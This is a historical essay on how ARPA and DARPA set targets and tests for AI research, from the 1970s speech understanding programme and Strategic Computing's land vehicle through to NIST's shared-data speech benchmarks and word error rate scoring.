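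The finished network for the 1,011-word task had 15,000 points and took 13 hours to compile. When someone spoke, the program cut the sound into short segments and moved through the network one segment at a time. It scored how well each point matched the segment, added this to the total for the path so far, and dropped every path whose total fell too far behind the best one. Lowerre and Reddy used trial runs to find how far behind was too far. Typically the program examined only about 3 per cent of the points. It ran faster when one path stood out than when several scored about the same, because it had fewer paths to follow.

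Hearsay-II, by contrast, used a dozen or so independent programs, each handling one level of speech, such as syllables, words or phrases. They all read and wrote guesses on a shared data structure called a blackboard, so a good guess about one phrase could prompt another program to look for the words beside it. The system was slower and had to discard possibilities early. Its first pass over the sound found only about 75 per cent of the words the speaker had said.

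Erman and colleagues, who included Reddy, give three reasons for Harpy's better score. Because it was fast, it could pursue doubtful paths for longer and was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for word boundaries. And its builders had tuned it far more, partly because each test run took less computing and partly because they had settled its structure earlier, while Hearsay-II and HWIM both went through a massive change late in the programme. The version of Hearsay-II tested in September dated only from August.

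Harpy's design closely fitted the specification. The targets allowed an artificial grammar, so the compiler could list the whole language in advance, and specified a constrained task, so the list was small enough to store. The targets also based scoring on meaning, so small confusions between similar words often did not lower the score. Harpy could recognise only the sentences in its network, and would at best have matched anything else to the nearest of them. Reddy pointed out that CMU had designed Hearsay-II to respond even when a speaker departed from the expected language, but the September test gave no credit for that. Researchers later reused Hearsay-II's blackboard to interpret signals from several sensors, work out protein structures and analyse images, and Hearsay-II became the more influential design.

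The network also grew very large as the language became richer. Harpy needed too much memory to extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words, the figure ARPA had started from in 1971, so CMU was already working on Locust, a version that kept the network on disk.

Reddy gives a few results for the conditions that the study group had negotiated out of the targets. They come from an easier task, recognising strings of spoken digits, on which Harpy got 2 per cent of words wrong. When CMU replaced the tuning for each speaker with general sound patterns and tested 20 people, ten of them new to the system, the error rose to 7 per cent. Over a telephone it rose to as much as 11 per cent, depending on line noise. A recogniser that made so many mistakes with ten words would have performed poorly with a thousand, so probably no system could have passed without the concessions on speakers and sound.

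### Samuel's objection

Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned from experience, objected to the targets while the programme was still running. By then he was at McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford and wanted to apply the same kind of learning to speech. Stanford University's *A Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973) asked for about $225,000 over two years to pay three researchers and a few students. Samuel planned to use tables that would learn from examples which features of the sound went with which speech sounds, and would adapt to new speakers. He offered them to the other contractors as a common first stage, which would have let ARPA compare the rest of their systems fairly because each would have started from the same analysis of the sound. His eventual aim was a machine that understood an unknown speaker on any subject.

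By November 1973 Samuel had decided that ARPA should change the programme's aim. He thought it had already shown that machines could understand a narrow range of sentences from a few speakers within the planned time. Xerox, IBM and Bell had entered the field, and he expected the groups to stop cooperating as soon as a product was in sight. So he wanted ARPA to give up rigidly limited subjects and work on something close to general English, rich enough that a person could talk to the machine much as they would to an eighth-grade pupil. New speakers would need to repeat one or two sentences at most. Researchers would face the extended problem from the start, so they would not have to ask whether their work could be extended.

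Samuel also noted that a wider aim would keep a place for smaller groups, which would otherwise have little to do as the limited systems neared completion. His own group was small, so he stood to benefit.

He was wrong about how far the narrow problem had been solved, as three of the four systems showed three years later, but right that the hard part was analysing the sound. Lea found in 1977 that every group he visited named better analysis of speech sounds as a major need, and that five years of work on grammar and meaning had made this the bottleneck again. Reddy later thought that even Hearsay-I's organisation would have been enough to meet the targets if its builders had known as much about speech sounds as CMU did by 1977.

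ARPA kept the 1971 targets, though two of the contractors behaved as if they partly agreed with Samuel. Lea judged that BBN and SDC had aimed to handle a sizeable part of spoken English and to do longer-range research, which left them too little time to test and restrict their systems to reach 90 per cent. SRI wanted its system to handle conversation. Its part of the joint system concerned the American, Soviet and British fleets, and a user could ask "What is the speed of the Lafayette?" and then "The Ethan Allen?". None of the targets gave credit for understanding a follow-up question like this. Walker acknowledged that another system had met the specifications, but thought the advances in grammar, meaning and dialogue were more important for the future.

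### Why the money stopped

ARPA did not follow the programme with another of the same kind. The contractors were still at work in 1976, although popular histories often say that ARPA cancelled the work in 1974, feeling duped after it learned that CMU's system understood only words in a set order. That restriction could not have come as a surprise, because the 1971 list that ARPA had accepted explicitly allowed a highly artificial syntax.

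ARPA seems to have decided to end the programme before the results were in. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, Major Carlstrom of IPTO opened a workshop by telling the contractors that "funding is reaching a very strained point" and that the programme would end in another year. He said ARPA wanted to keep the technology moving but would probably find it hard to pay as much as before. He had invited other agencies partly to find out what they planned to spend. Several of their speakers described machines that recognised single words from small vocabularies, including an Army project and one at the Federal Aviation Administration. Those machines were closer to immediate use than a system that took minutes to understand a question about documents. ARPA's new director, George Heilmeier, was also pressing IPTO for work with a visible military use.

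CMU's researchers could fairly say that they had kept their promise. But if ARPA was already planning in 1975 to spend less, then neither Harpy's success nor the failure of the other three systems could have decided whether the programme was renewed. The written targets gave the contractors a goal and outsiders a way to check the result, but they did not commit ARPA to act on it.

The sponsors still had some interest in the work. In July 1977 the armed services and ARPA hired Lea and June Shoup to review the programme and recommend further research. They visited the contractors, asked what each would do with one more year or with five, and sent a questionnaire to about 100 researchers. Many of the questions they set out to answer concerned conditions that the 1971 group had excluded: noise, varied dialects, little or no training for each speaker, real military tasks and computers of moderate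 size. Lea also wanted future systems to be tested on the same speech and the same task. Failing that, he asked for a way to judge whether 50 per cent correct on a hard task was better than 95 per cent on an easy one.

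## Military relevance and dated milestones

ARPA accepted the speech researchers' targets less than two years after Congress told the Defense Department to fund only research with a military use. Congress had not required tests, but from 1975 a new ARPA director required both tests and military relevance. In the 1980s the agency won money from Congress with a promise to build three military machines by set dates.

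### The Mansfield Amendment

Section 203 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1970 barred the Pentagon from spending that year's money on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who cared mainly about which agencies paid for science. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* quotes his complaint that the Pentagon would spend $311 million on the kind of basic research that universities do, compared with $277 million for the NSF. He hoped to cut the military figure to a quarter of the NSF's by mid-1971.

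The Pentagon first replied that it already supported only relevant work and expected no new kind of review. Mansfield objected, and on 2 December 1969 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered project managers to state in writing each project's purpose and military use. Donald MacArthur, a Pentagon research official, said it was very difficult to connect a project to a military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps".

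GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. Officials had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, and the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434. Of these, 220 involved fiscal 1970 money, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of that year's funds for basic research. The Navy ended 14 years of work on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Pentagon had not defined "direct and apparent", so decisions depended on who reviewed the project. Navy officers who worked closely with physicists rejected five of 200 general physics projects, but their superiors eventually rejected 47.

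ARPA judged all 403 of its projects relevant to the military. Its managers, sometimes with help from contractors, described each project, the broad problem it belonged to and at least one potential military application. They did not draw up a list of military functions because they thought each project's function would be obvious from its description. The auditors had doubts about several projects, including one, expected to cost nearly $9.6 million, that was building computer tools for behavioural scientists at two universities. Officials in the armed services told the auditors that nearly any project could count as relevant with "the proper phrases". ARPA's director told Congress that the agency had already steered its research towards defence in 1967 and 1968.

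The amendment put a written promise on file for every project, and nobody had to check later whether it had come true. SRI had made the same kind of unchecked promise for Shakey in 1965.

Section 203 covered only one year's funding. According to The Portal Wiki, later legislation softened some restrictions, but the main change persisted. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* reports that when Licklider returned to run IPTO for a second term, the agency now wanted relevance and products, and he could not get approval for a programme on management information because the mood in Congress had changed.

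### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, an electronics researcher who had developed the liquid crystal display at RCA, became director around the start of 1975. The agency was DARPA by then, though he recalled using either name, depending on the audience. Every project needed an order with the director's signature before money could flow, and some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders. Heilmeier read them all. In an interview for DARPA (2007) he listed the questions that he and his staff asked, which they called the "Catechism":

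1. What are you trying to do? (Answer without jargon.)
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
4. If you succeed beyond your wildest dreams, what difference will it make to national security?
5. What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
6. How long will it take, and how much will it cost?
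7. "What are the midterm and final exams?"

Heilmeier's fourth question continued the demand for relevance. The seventh required every proposer to name a test before receiving funding, as the speech group had done in 1971. If Heilmeier didn't already have a test in mind, researchers could still choose one that suited them.

Heilmeier recalled that the AI laboratories at first told him that their job was basic research and his was to get them the money. He answered that they expected money without proposals and sent him no reports from which he could judge their progress. So he gave them military problems, including identifying who was tapping out a Morse code message and finding submarines in sonar recordings, which a few Navy specialists could do by looking at wiggly lines on paper. Both could be tested by checking who had sent the message or whether there had been a submarine. Heilmeier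 said that the researchers were "reasonably successful" at both, but gave no figures. In return, DARPA went on funding basic research, and he could tell Congress that AI was doing something useful.

In April 1975 Licklider warned the heads of the AI laboratories that DARPA would no longer fund the field as an open-ended stream of research. Heilmeier wanted most of the work redirected to testing what AI could already do for the military, and he wanted the NSF or another agency to take on more of the basic research. The AI budget would stay level for the time being, but application work would have to be paid for out of it. DARPA had spent more than $50 million on AI by then. Licklider admitted that when a director asked defence officials what the country had gained from it, most said "nothing" or that they did not know. He also complained that the front office tended to judge IPTO's programmes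 by asking the Pentagon offices that might one day use the results.

McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford was rewriting a proposal at the time. In February he agreed to open it by explaining, for readers without scientific training, which problems AI might solve and when, and to move the technical material to appendices. Licklider had also asked whether he could leave out all mention of chess. McCarthy cited the Russian computer scientist A. S. Kronrod, who had called chess the fruit fly of AI. Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, McCarthy argued, but a geneticist cannot keep a thousand elephants in a bottle. He then tried to draw an analogy between his chess problem and one in military intelligence.

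In August IPTO told him that he was asking for far more money than it had budgeted. The agency's leaders did not want to spend so much on formal reasoning, because understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence, but IPTO liked the new direction of the laboratory's vision research. DARPA's pressure had changed the language of Stanford's proposal and how much weight it gave each subject. It probably did much less to change how McCarthy's group judged its work on proofs, since the agency objected to the subject itself and a better test would not have met that objection.

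Other researchers had to promise results by a date. Telepolis quotes an account of one proposal that had to be completely restructured to include milestones. Les Earnest, who helped run the Stanford laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries". In his 1991 interview with Norberg, Newell also discussed Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, particularly speech recognition.

### Kahn, Cooper and the three applications

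DARPA made its largest set of dated promises in Strategic Computing, a research programme on chips, computers and AI that it launched in 1983. Robert Kahn, the head of IPTO, wanted to develop general technology first, then release it and find uses for it. He thought it was almost pointless to specify machines that depended on research nobody had done yet.

Robert Cooper, whom Heilmeier had recommended as a possible director of DARPA, accepted that research was uncertain but did not think Washington would pay for Kahn's version. The Good Science Project, an American group concerned with science funding, quotes the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman on his reasoning. Cooper thought a phrase such as "technology base" did "not mean much to those outside the computer community". In his view, Congress needed to know which new weapons it was buying, and each weapon needed a target date and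 milestones to show that the work was on course.

Cooper asked Clinton Kelly, an engineer, to define the applications, and Kelly helped outline three. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would scout battlefields for the Army without a driver. The Pilot's Associate would advise a pilot as a "virtual crew member". Battle management software would help commanders, mainly in the Navy, follow events and plan operations. Kahn gave way, but he saw this as a NASA style of working, aimed at particular machines.

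Planners then used the applications to set numerical targets for the rest of the programme. They estimated that the land vehicle's computer would have to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions a second and fit into a cube about four feet on a side. Ordinary machines of the time executed 30 or 40 million, so computer designers had to aim for an increase of at least several hundredfold. Planners also based the speech targets on where the systems would be used, with a large vocabulary for a quiet office and a small one for noisy places.

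To set the vehicle's milestones, Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, asked experienced vision researchers what such a machine could do and when. Kelly found their answers far too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers protested, and the two sides compromised. Ohlander still thought the project "a real stretch". In 1971, by contrast, the speech researchers had persuaded ARPA to lower its figures.

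New contracting laws also changed how DARPA found its researchers. According to the Good Science Project, an IPTO manager in the 1960s and 1970s might call a researcher and ask if they wanted a project.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA wanted a vehicle that could travel more than thirty miles in one trip, at up to nearly forty miles an hour, while planning its own route and avoiding obstacles. The Army saw no acute need for one and committed no money. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a 42-month contract worth $10.6 million, with the University of Maryland as its partner for vision. Late in 1984 DARPA brought the first demonstration forward by six months, to May 1985.

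| Date | What the vehicle had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a road on the company's test site for about 1,000 m, with no real obstacles | Finished in about 1,000 seconds, or 3.6 km/h |
| November 1985 | Drive at 10 km/h, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h or more, stop at a junction, turn round and repeat the course | Passed |
| 1986 | Drive at 20 km/h on a 10 km track with junctions and some obstacles | Passed |
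| Summer 1987 | No set target; a trial of another contractor's planning software | Chose its own route over open country and drove round gullies, bushes and rocks |
| Final goal | Scout a battlefield, with a range of over 48 km and a top speed of almost 64 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988 |

At the first demonstration, a video camera on top of the vehicle filmed the road. One set of programs cleaned up the image, found its edges with Maryland's algorithms and located the centre line. A second set, the reasoning system, compared the result with earlier ones. If the new result looked unreliable, it substituted a more believable path based on earlier images, and the vehicle followed that path.

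Martin needed this substitute partly because the vision system often could not keep up with the vehicle. The system built just over 200 models of the road along the course, about one every five metres, or every five seconds. With the same software at 20 km/h, the vehicle would have covered about 28 metres between models, and at the final speed nearly 90. A team that has to meet a speed target on a given date can process images faster, or it can use fewer images and rely more on prediction. In May 1985 the vision system controlled the vehicle for about 85 per cent of the distance, and the reasoning system controlled it for the rest.

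For the November test, DARPA barred the reasoning system from overriding the vision system. But Martin now had a laser range finder to detect obstacles and gave the software a digital map of the track. The vehicle's success at 10 km/h is good evidence that it could drive that road, but much weaker evidence that it could drive an unfamiliar one.

In the company's own tests, the vehicle behaved very differently from day to day as light, shadows and road conditions changed. The team had hoped that one approach to vision would cover most situations, but they seemed likely to need many separate algorithms. One contractor's obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration roads but failed in a car park.

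Martin had little time to fix such problems. The team could begin preparing for a demonstration six months ahead, soon after finishing the previous one, and once ran 400 tests in two months. Kelly added to the pressure by issuing news releases and inviting the press to watch some runs. The company relied mostly on proven components and concentrated on passing the next test.

### What the milestones did to vision research

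The programme brought the university researchers money, as DARPA's budget for vision research rose from its usual $2 million or $3 million a year to $8 million or $9 million. The researchers were also supposed to get a vehicle on which to try their ideas, but Martin had too little time to offer it to them.

In 1985 Ohlander decided to fund another vehicle. He suspected that a contractor with milestones to meet would have little reason to try the newest techniques, and he wanted "to see what a university could do with a lot less money". CMU won the contract and received $1.2 million for the first two vehicles, which it called NavLab. Students and computers could ride on board, so the team could fix a fault and retest immediately.

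Because CMU had no yearly speed test to pass, its researchers could use very slow methods that modeled the surroundings more accurately, assuming that faster computers would arrive. From mid-1986 they also installed their own route-planning and obstacle-detection software on Martin's vehicle, which made its best run the following summer.

After a demonstration in November 1987, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers discussed the next phase. Takeo Kanade of CMU praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques to put together for a demonstration. Kanade's university ran the rival vehicle and stood to gain from this argument, but Martin's test record supports him. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers.

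Few researchers came to work with the vehicle, and many preferred to take images from its sensors back to their laboratories. The first phase had cost over $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. One Army officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project a few days after Kelly left the agency.

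NavLab continued, and in 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a CMU student, published a paper on ALVINN, a three-layer neural network he had trained on about 1,200 simulated road images. At first ALVINN steered about as well as CMU's hand-written methods, but by 1990 Pomerleau was ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a later system steered a NavLab vehicle 98 per cent of the way from Washington to San Diego.

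### The Pilot's Associate and battle management

The other two applications had customers who wanted them. The Air Force largely ran the Pilot's Associate, and in 1986 DARPA awarded McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million and Lockheed $13.2 million to build versions of it. Each company agreed to pay half the development costs, hoping for an advantage in bidding for the next fighter. Both relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists.

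In March 1988 Lockheed showed its version in a simulated cockpit. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to simulate 30 minutes of flight. This did not worry the planners, who expected fast enough computers by about 1990.

The Air Force hoped to have a system ready for aircraft within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear the project would not achieve this. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft, and faster computers did not solve that. Captain Sheila Banks and Major Carl Lizza, who led the work for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that the project had uncovered many research gaps. One was the lack of methods for checking whether expert systems work correctly, so the sponsors had no good way to tell how far to trust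 a successful demonstration.

The battle management project produced a tool that the Navy used. At Pearl Harbor, engineers set up computers in a room near the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet and fed them the same data headquarters received. Naval officers tried the software under working conditions and told the developers what to change. The first expert system arrived in June 1986, and by 1987 some tasks that used to take fifteen hours took as little as 90 minutes. The comparison doesn't cover the quality of the resulting plans, but it does measure time saved on work the Navy already did. The Navy soon used the system to help monitor ships.

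Most of the CMU researchers who worked on a related system for individual ships had no security clearance and could not see the Navy's real data. They developed the system on invented data and handed over a new version twice a year to find out how it performed. The restriction was an accidental safeguard, because each handover tested the software on data the researchers had never seen and so could not have fitted it to.

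### Critics and two verdicts

The press began to doubt the programme almost at once. In 1984 Michael Schrage of the Washington Post reported that it was falling behind and quoted a Pentagon insider who called its projects "duds". The Good Science Project replies that battle management was becoming a clear success within two years. The criticism applied better to the land vehicle, which many experienced vision researchers had thought premature.

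The fullest history is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), which discusses the vehicle under the heading "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". In their account, the ambitious version of the project lasted only three years, DARPA quietly abandoned the milestones, and what remained was a very expensive test bed for researchers who hardly used it.

The book began as a DARPA contract. The office director who commissioned it wanted the historians to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues. Lawyers and administrators argued for months about who would control the text. A later director decided that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. He withdrew support, and Roland and his university covered the shortfall. The book is therefore unlikely to be biased in the agency's favour, though the historians never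 had complete access to the records.

The Good Science Project takes much of its evidence from Roland and Shiman but reaches a more favorable verdict. It argues that the land vehicle may have done more for DARPA's basic technology than the other two applications combined, because it forced researchers to make their ideas work on a real road. It quotes Richard Van Atta, who wrote technical histories of DARPA. In his view, vision researchers had concentrated on defining terms until the vehicle gave their techniques one of their first practical tests. The group also credits DARPA with changing course quickly once CMU had proved the better choice.

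The two accounts differ mainly over how much credit the vehicle deserves for NavLab. CMU had already been testing its algorithms on an earlier robot, the Terregator, and Ohlander funded NavLab because he distrusted the effect of Martin's milestones. The most important advance in driving came from a team that DARPA had excused from the yearly tests. Yet Congress had agreed to a larger computing budget because of the applications, and some of that money reached CMU. The promise of a driverless scout therefore helped pay for good research, but the dated speed targets did little to guide it.

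### Off-road speed after the land vehicle

DARPA kept measuring speed, but under different conditions. In *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*, Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) criticise programmes that end with one large demonstration, because developers cannot learn from their mistakes. At worst, they write, testers choose conditions that make success likely. They cite a report for the National Academies that found off-road speed in difficult terrain had only doubled in ten years.

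In a programme that started in 2004, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles, DARPA gave eight teams identical robots. Every month the teams sent in their software, and DARPA ran it on a course of about 100 metres that it had changed since the last test. It also ran a standard program on the same course and calculated:

score = team's average speed ÷ standard program's average speed

A muddy or overgrown course slowed both the team's program and the standard one, so the score allowed for difficulty much better than a speed in kilometres per hour. A team could move on to the second phase if it beat the standard program by 10 per cent in two of the last three tests. All eight did, with scores from 1.2 to 2.2, and DARPA set the next target at 3. Jackel and colleagues conclude that the programme had cut the time needed to double off-road speed from ten years to less than three. Only the best results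 support this conclusion, and the ten-year figure did not come from these robots or courses. The comparison among the eight teams is much better supported.

DARPA returned to military off-road driving in 2021 with RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency). The programme aimed to produce software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle over rough ground at "mission-relevant speeds", without GPS or a pre-made map. DARPA announced in *RACER's finish line* (14 January 2026) that the programme was ending after its eighth experiment.

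The announcement describes two trials with soldiers. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas used a RACER vehicle with a rocket-propelled charge that clears a path through a minefield. In November, a cavalry regiment sent smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle in California. Stuart Young, the programme manager, said such vehicles could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. He also said the team could retrain the software for new terrain in a day instead of the usual weeks.

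The reconnaissance trial is close to what SRI forecast for the 1970s and what DARPA offered Congress in 1983. But the announcement gives no target speed, no measured speed, and no count of failed runs. It ends by recommending the technology to private equity firms as an investment.

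## Repeated tests on shared data

While Martin Marietta was preparing its vehicle for the next scheduled demonstration, DARPA's speech researchers were testing their programs on shared recordings. From March 1987 they did this about twice a year and reported how many words the programs got wrong. This was the start of the common task method, in which every team gets the same data and a neutral body scores them on test items they have not seen. Highleyman had already offered his punched cards to other laboratories in 1963, and ARPA's own study group had asked for public recordings in 1971. DARPA then made regular scoring a condition of funding.

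### Pierce's charge and the budget

The scoring was partly an answer to John Pierce, who had chaired ALPAC. In his 1969 letter on speech recognition, he accused researchers of living off promises. IEEE slides (2021) quote part of the abstract: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a ruder remark from the letter: "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor".

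Pierce also complained that the field gained no basic or certain knowledge from its machines, and that its researchers had experiences instead of doing experiments, according to *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows his title. Bell stopped its own research on speech recognition as a result, and a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it some years later.

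In the mid-1980s the DARPA programme manager Charles Wayne revived funding for speech and language research by emphasising evaluation, an idea that Church (2017) calls "glamour-and-deceit-proof" in *Emerging trends*. Church, a computational linguist, blames Pierce's criticisms for the earlier gap in funding and thinks no other sort of programme could have won money at the time, at least in America.

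Both claims are overstated. ARPA began its speech understanding programme two years after Pierce's letter, so the letter cannot have caused the gap alone, and the lean years came after 1976. DARPA was also funding vehicles and cockpit software in the mid-1980s on the basis of demonstrations. For speech, though, Church is probably right. A manager who wanted money for speech research had to explain why it would go better than last time, and a director or a congressman could understand a falling error rate without knowing phonetics.

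Wayne may not have started the tests. Koch and Peterson credit the idea to his colleague Allen Sears, who had only a small budget in 1985 and wanted to show immediately what DARPA got for it. They credit Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, with organising the first contest. But DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the workshop where researchers discussed the first tests, names Commander Sears as the programme's manager. Most likely, Sears began the tests and Wayne built a larger programme on them.

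### One round of testing

David Pallett organised the tests at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, traces the plans back to a Strategic Computing draft of December 1985 and describes the first round:

1. BBN defined the task by writing about 2,200 sentences of the kind a naval officer might put to a database about ships and ports. The task went by the name of Resource Management, and its vocabulary came to just under 1,000 words.
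2. Texas Instruments recorded people reading the sentences aloud. About half of the recordings were for training, and the Bureau passed these on to the contractors.
3. The Bureau chose test sentences from the other half and sent 100 each to BBN and CMU in the last week of February. The contractors had to process every sentence twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could come next and once without. They could not tune their programs on the test recordings.
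4. Scoring software compared each program's output with the sentence the speaker had read, and counted the errors.
5. BBN reported its results at a workshop in San Diego in late March, and CMU followed about a month later. For the next round the Bureau chose more sentences.

This first round was only partly neutral. BBN, one of the two contestants, had written the sentences. It also wanted test speakers who had finished recording all 600 of their training sentences, and the Bureau picked four with that in mind. Each contractor scored its own results with its own software. Both had the complete list of sentences, including the test sentences, and in some cases researchers had fitted their grammars to it.

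Pallett recorded these faults himself and fixed some of them. By October 1987 the Bureau had written standard scoring software. By 1991 the teams were sending their programs' output to NIST for scoring, and NIST marked anything that arrived after midnight on the due date as "LATE". From the beginning, contractors had to include every sentence in the total, even those their programs rejected as too hard.

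The early rounds still included some live demonstration. In March 1987, three "live talkers" visited both laboratories, and each read 30 sentences into a microphone. Two of them were supposed to wait for the computer to recognise each sentence before reading the next, but the programs got through only three to five sentences in half an hour. Everyone found the visits laborious, and the organisers dropped them from the June 1988 round. After that, the researchers compared their programs only on recordings.

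### Counting the wrong words

The score was the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says the ten words "show me all the ships that are now in port" and the program prints "show me all chips that are now in a port", it has dropped "the", turned "ships" into "chips" and added "a". Three errors in ten words is an error rate of 30 per cent.

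The program also got eight of the ten spoken words right, or 80 per cent. This figure and the error rate do not add up to 100 because only the error rate includes added words. Counting added words prevents a program from scoring well just by printing many guesses. A program that printed fifty guesses for every spoken word might get nearly all the words right, but its error rate would be close to 5,000 per cent.

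The scoring software first matches printed words to spoken ones by finding the pairing with the smallest total penalty. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1988) reports simulations by a researcher named Hunt, who found that this method underestimates the error rates of bad programs because some random words line up with correct ones by chance. When the true error rate was 181 per cent, the software estimated about 154. The estimate was off by less than a tenth of a point when the true rate was near 6.5 per cent, so the scores became more accurate as the programs improved.

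The word error rate ignores meaning. In the example, a ship's officer would hardly notice the missing "the" but could do nothing with "chips", yet each error adds ten points to the rate. ARPA's contractors had avoided this problem in 1976 by scoring the query that a system produced, but that score depended on each system's own task and database. With the word error rate, the Bureau could score any recogniser's output with the same software, without judging what the speaker meant.

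Giving every team the same sentences also removed the worst problem of 1976, when each team chose its own task and grammar. From June 1988 every team had to report results with the same grammar, a list of which words could follow which. Its perplexity was about 60, so on average the program faced a choice as hard as one among 60 equally likely words. Without a grammar, the perplexity was nominally 1,000.

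### What the scores showed

Koch and Peterson describe the first tests as a contest between expert rules, which CMU's entry relied on, and hidden Markov models, which BBN's used. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds, and learn the probabilities from recordings. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's program, told them that theory-minded linguists had derided the method as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly in 1987, and the statistical method won easily the next year, when five more teams took part.

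Pallett's notes make the first victory look much less clear. In March 1987 BBN's program was tested on four people whose voices it had trained on, while CMU's was tested on ten people whose voices were new to it. The two contractors also received different sentences. In October their test sets had only 100 sentences in common, and the Bureau first gave both kinds of system the same 300 sentences in June 1988. The later results do support Koch and Peterson's main point. By 1991 CMU was also entering a program built on hidden Markov models.

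The figures below come from Pallett's 1988 notes and from Pallett (1991), in *Session 2*, an overview of the February 1991 tests. The last figure is an estimate by Hy Murveit of SRI, a participant.

| Round | Speech and conditions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | Ship questions with a grammar, typical of the best results | 6.5% |
| October 1987 | Ship questions without a grammar, typical results | about 154% |
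| February 1991 | Ship questions from strangers, common grammar | 3.6% to 9.7% |
| February 1991 | Ship questions from familiar speakers, common grammar, best result | 1.8% |
| February 1991 | Unscripted questions about air travel, without the two worst speakers | about 15% |

The best programs of 1991 were almost certainly better than those of 1987, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For the October 1987 test, the Bureau reused some sentences that BBN's program had got wrong in March. It did this to make progress visible, but nobody carried out the comparison, and the reused sentences made the test harder.

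The older figures are even harder to compare. Harpy's 3 per cent error rate in 1976 looks better than the best results of 1987, but Harpy was tested on CMU's own task, and nobody can now find out how it would have done on the ship questions. Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by testing their programs on the same sentences.

NIST also checked whether the gaps between teams could be due to luck. In February 1991 CMU had the lowest error rate on unfamiliar voices, but its lead over two BBN programs in the share of sentences with no mistakes was too small to be statistically significant on a 300-sentence test. CMU's program got 3.6 per cent of words wrong and made at least one mistake in 19.3 per cent of sentences.

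### From ship questions to messages and documents

The speakers read the ship questions from a script, wearing noise-cancelling headset microphones. All twelve test speakers in June 1988 had a university degree. By 1990 DARPA had added a harder task, the Air Travel Information System, in which people made up their own questions about flights.

The speakers talked much less tidily. One person said "uh" 24 times in 12 sentences, and a program got about half of that speaker's words wrong. Patti Price of SRI remarked that the error rates made the new task look harder, "but we don't know why". The test sentences also varied in difficulty between rounds. For the main set of questions, perplexity was 18 in June 1990 and 22 in February 1991, so a team could improve its program and see little change in its score.

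The air travel task brought back the old aim of understanding. A system had to answer each question from a database, and NIST scored the answer as true, false or missing. A committee decided on "intuitive grounds" that a false answer was twice as bad as none:

score = 100 − (2 × percentage false + percentage unanswered)

The scoring counted a wrong answer as twice as bad as no answer. A system that answered 70 per cent of questions correctly, got 20 per cent wrong and left 10 per cent unanswered scored 50. If it had left the 20 per cent unanswered too, it would have scored 70. The weighting was a judgement about what users would tolerate, and researchers who wanted a good score had to design their systems around it.

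Written language was harder to score. Victor Zue of MIT, who chaired a session on evaluation at a 1989 DARPA workshop, said formal evaluation of language understanding was in many respects "an elusive goal". At the same session, Beth Sundheim of the Naval Ocean Systems Center announced the second Message Understanding Conference. Teams at these conferences wrote programs that read reports and filled in a form with the main facts, such as who did what and where. The organisers compared these forms with ones completed by people.

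In 1992 NIST and DARPA began the Text Retrieval Conference, in which programs searched a large collection for documents on a given topic. The conference scored them on precision, the share of the returned documents that were relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant documents that were returned. If 50 documents are relevant and a program returns 40, of which 30 are relevant, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall 60 per cent. The judges could not read the whole collection, so they read only the documents that the competing programs ranked highly. The recall figures therefore depended partly on which programs had entered.

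NIST kept changing the speech material too. Its *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a new series from April 2002 that included broadcast news and telephone conversations.

### What the tests gained

Pierce had said that researchers sold glamour. The tests made one sort of exaggeration much harder, because a contractor could no longer choose the sentences, leave out the failures or rely on an audience's impression. Koch and Peterson add that DARPA required the teams to explain their methods, which answered Pierce's complaint about knowledge. They also write that the winner got the grant, whereas Pallett describes regular checks on systems that DARPA was already paying for.

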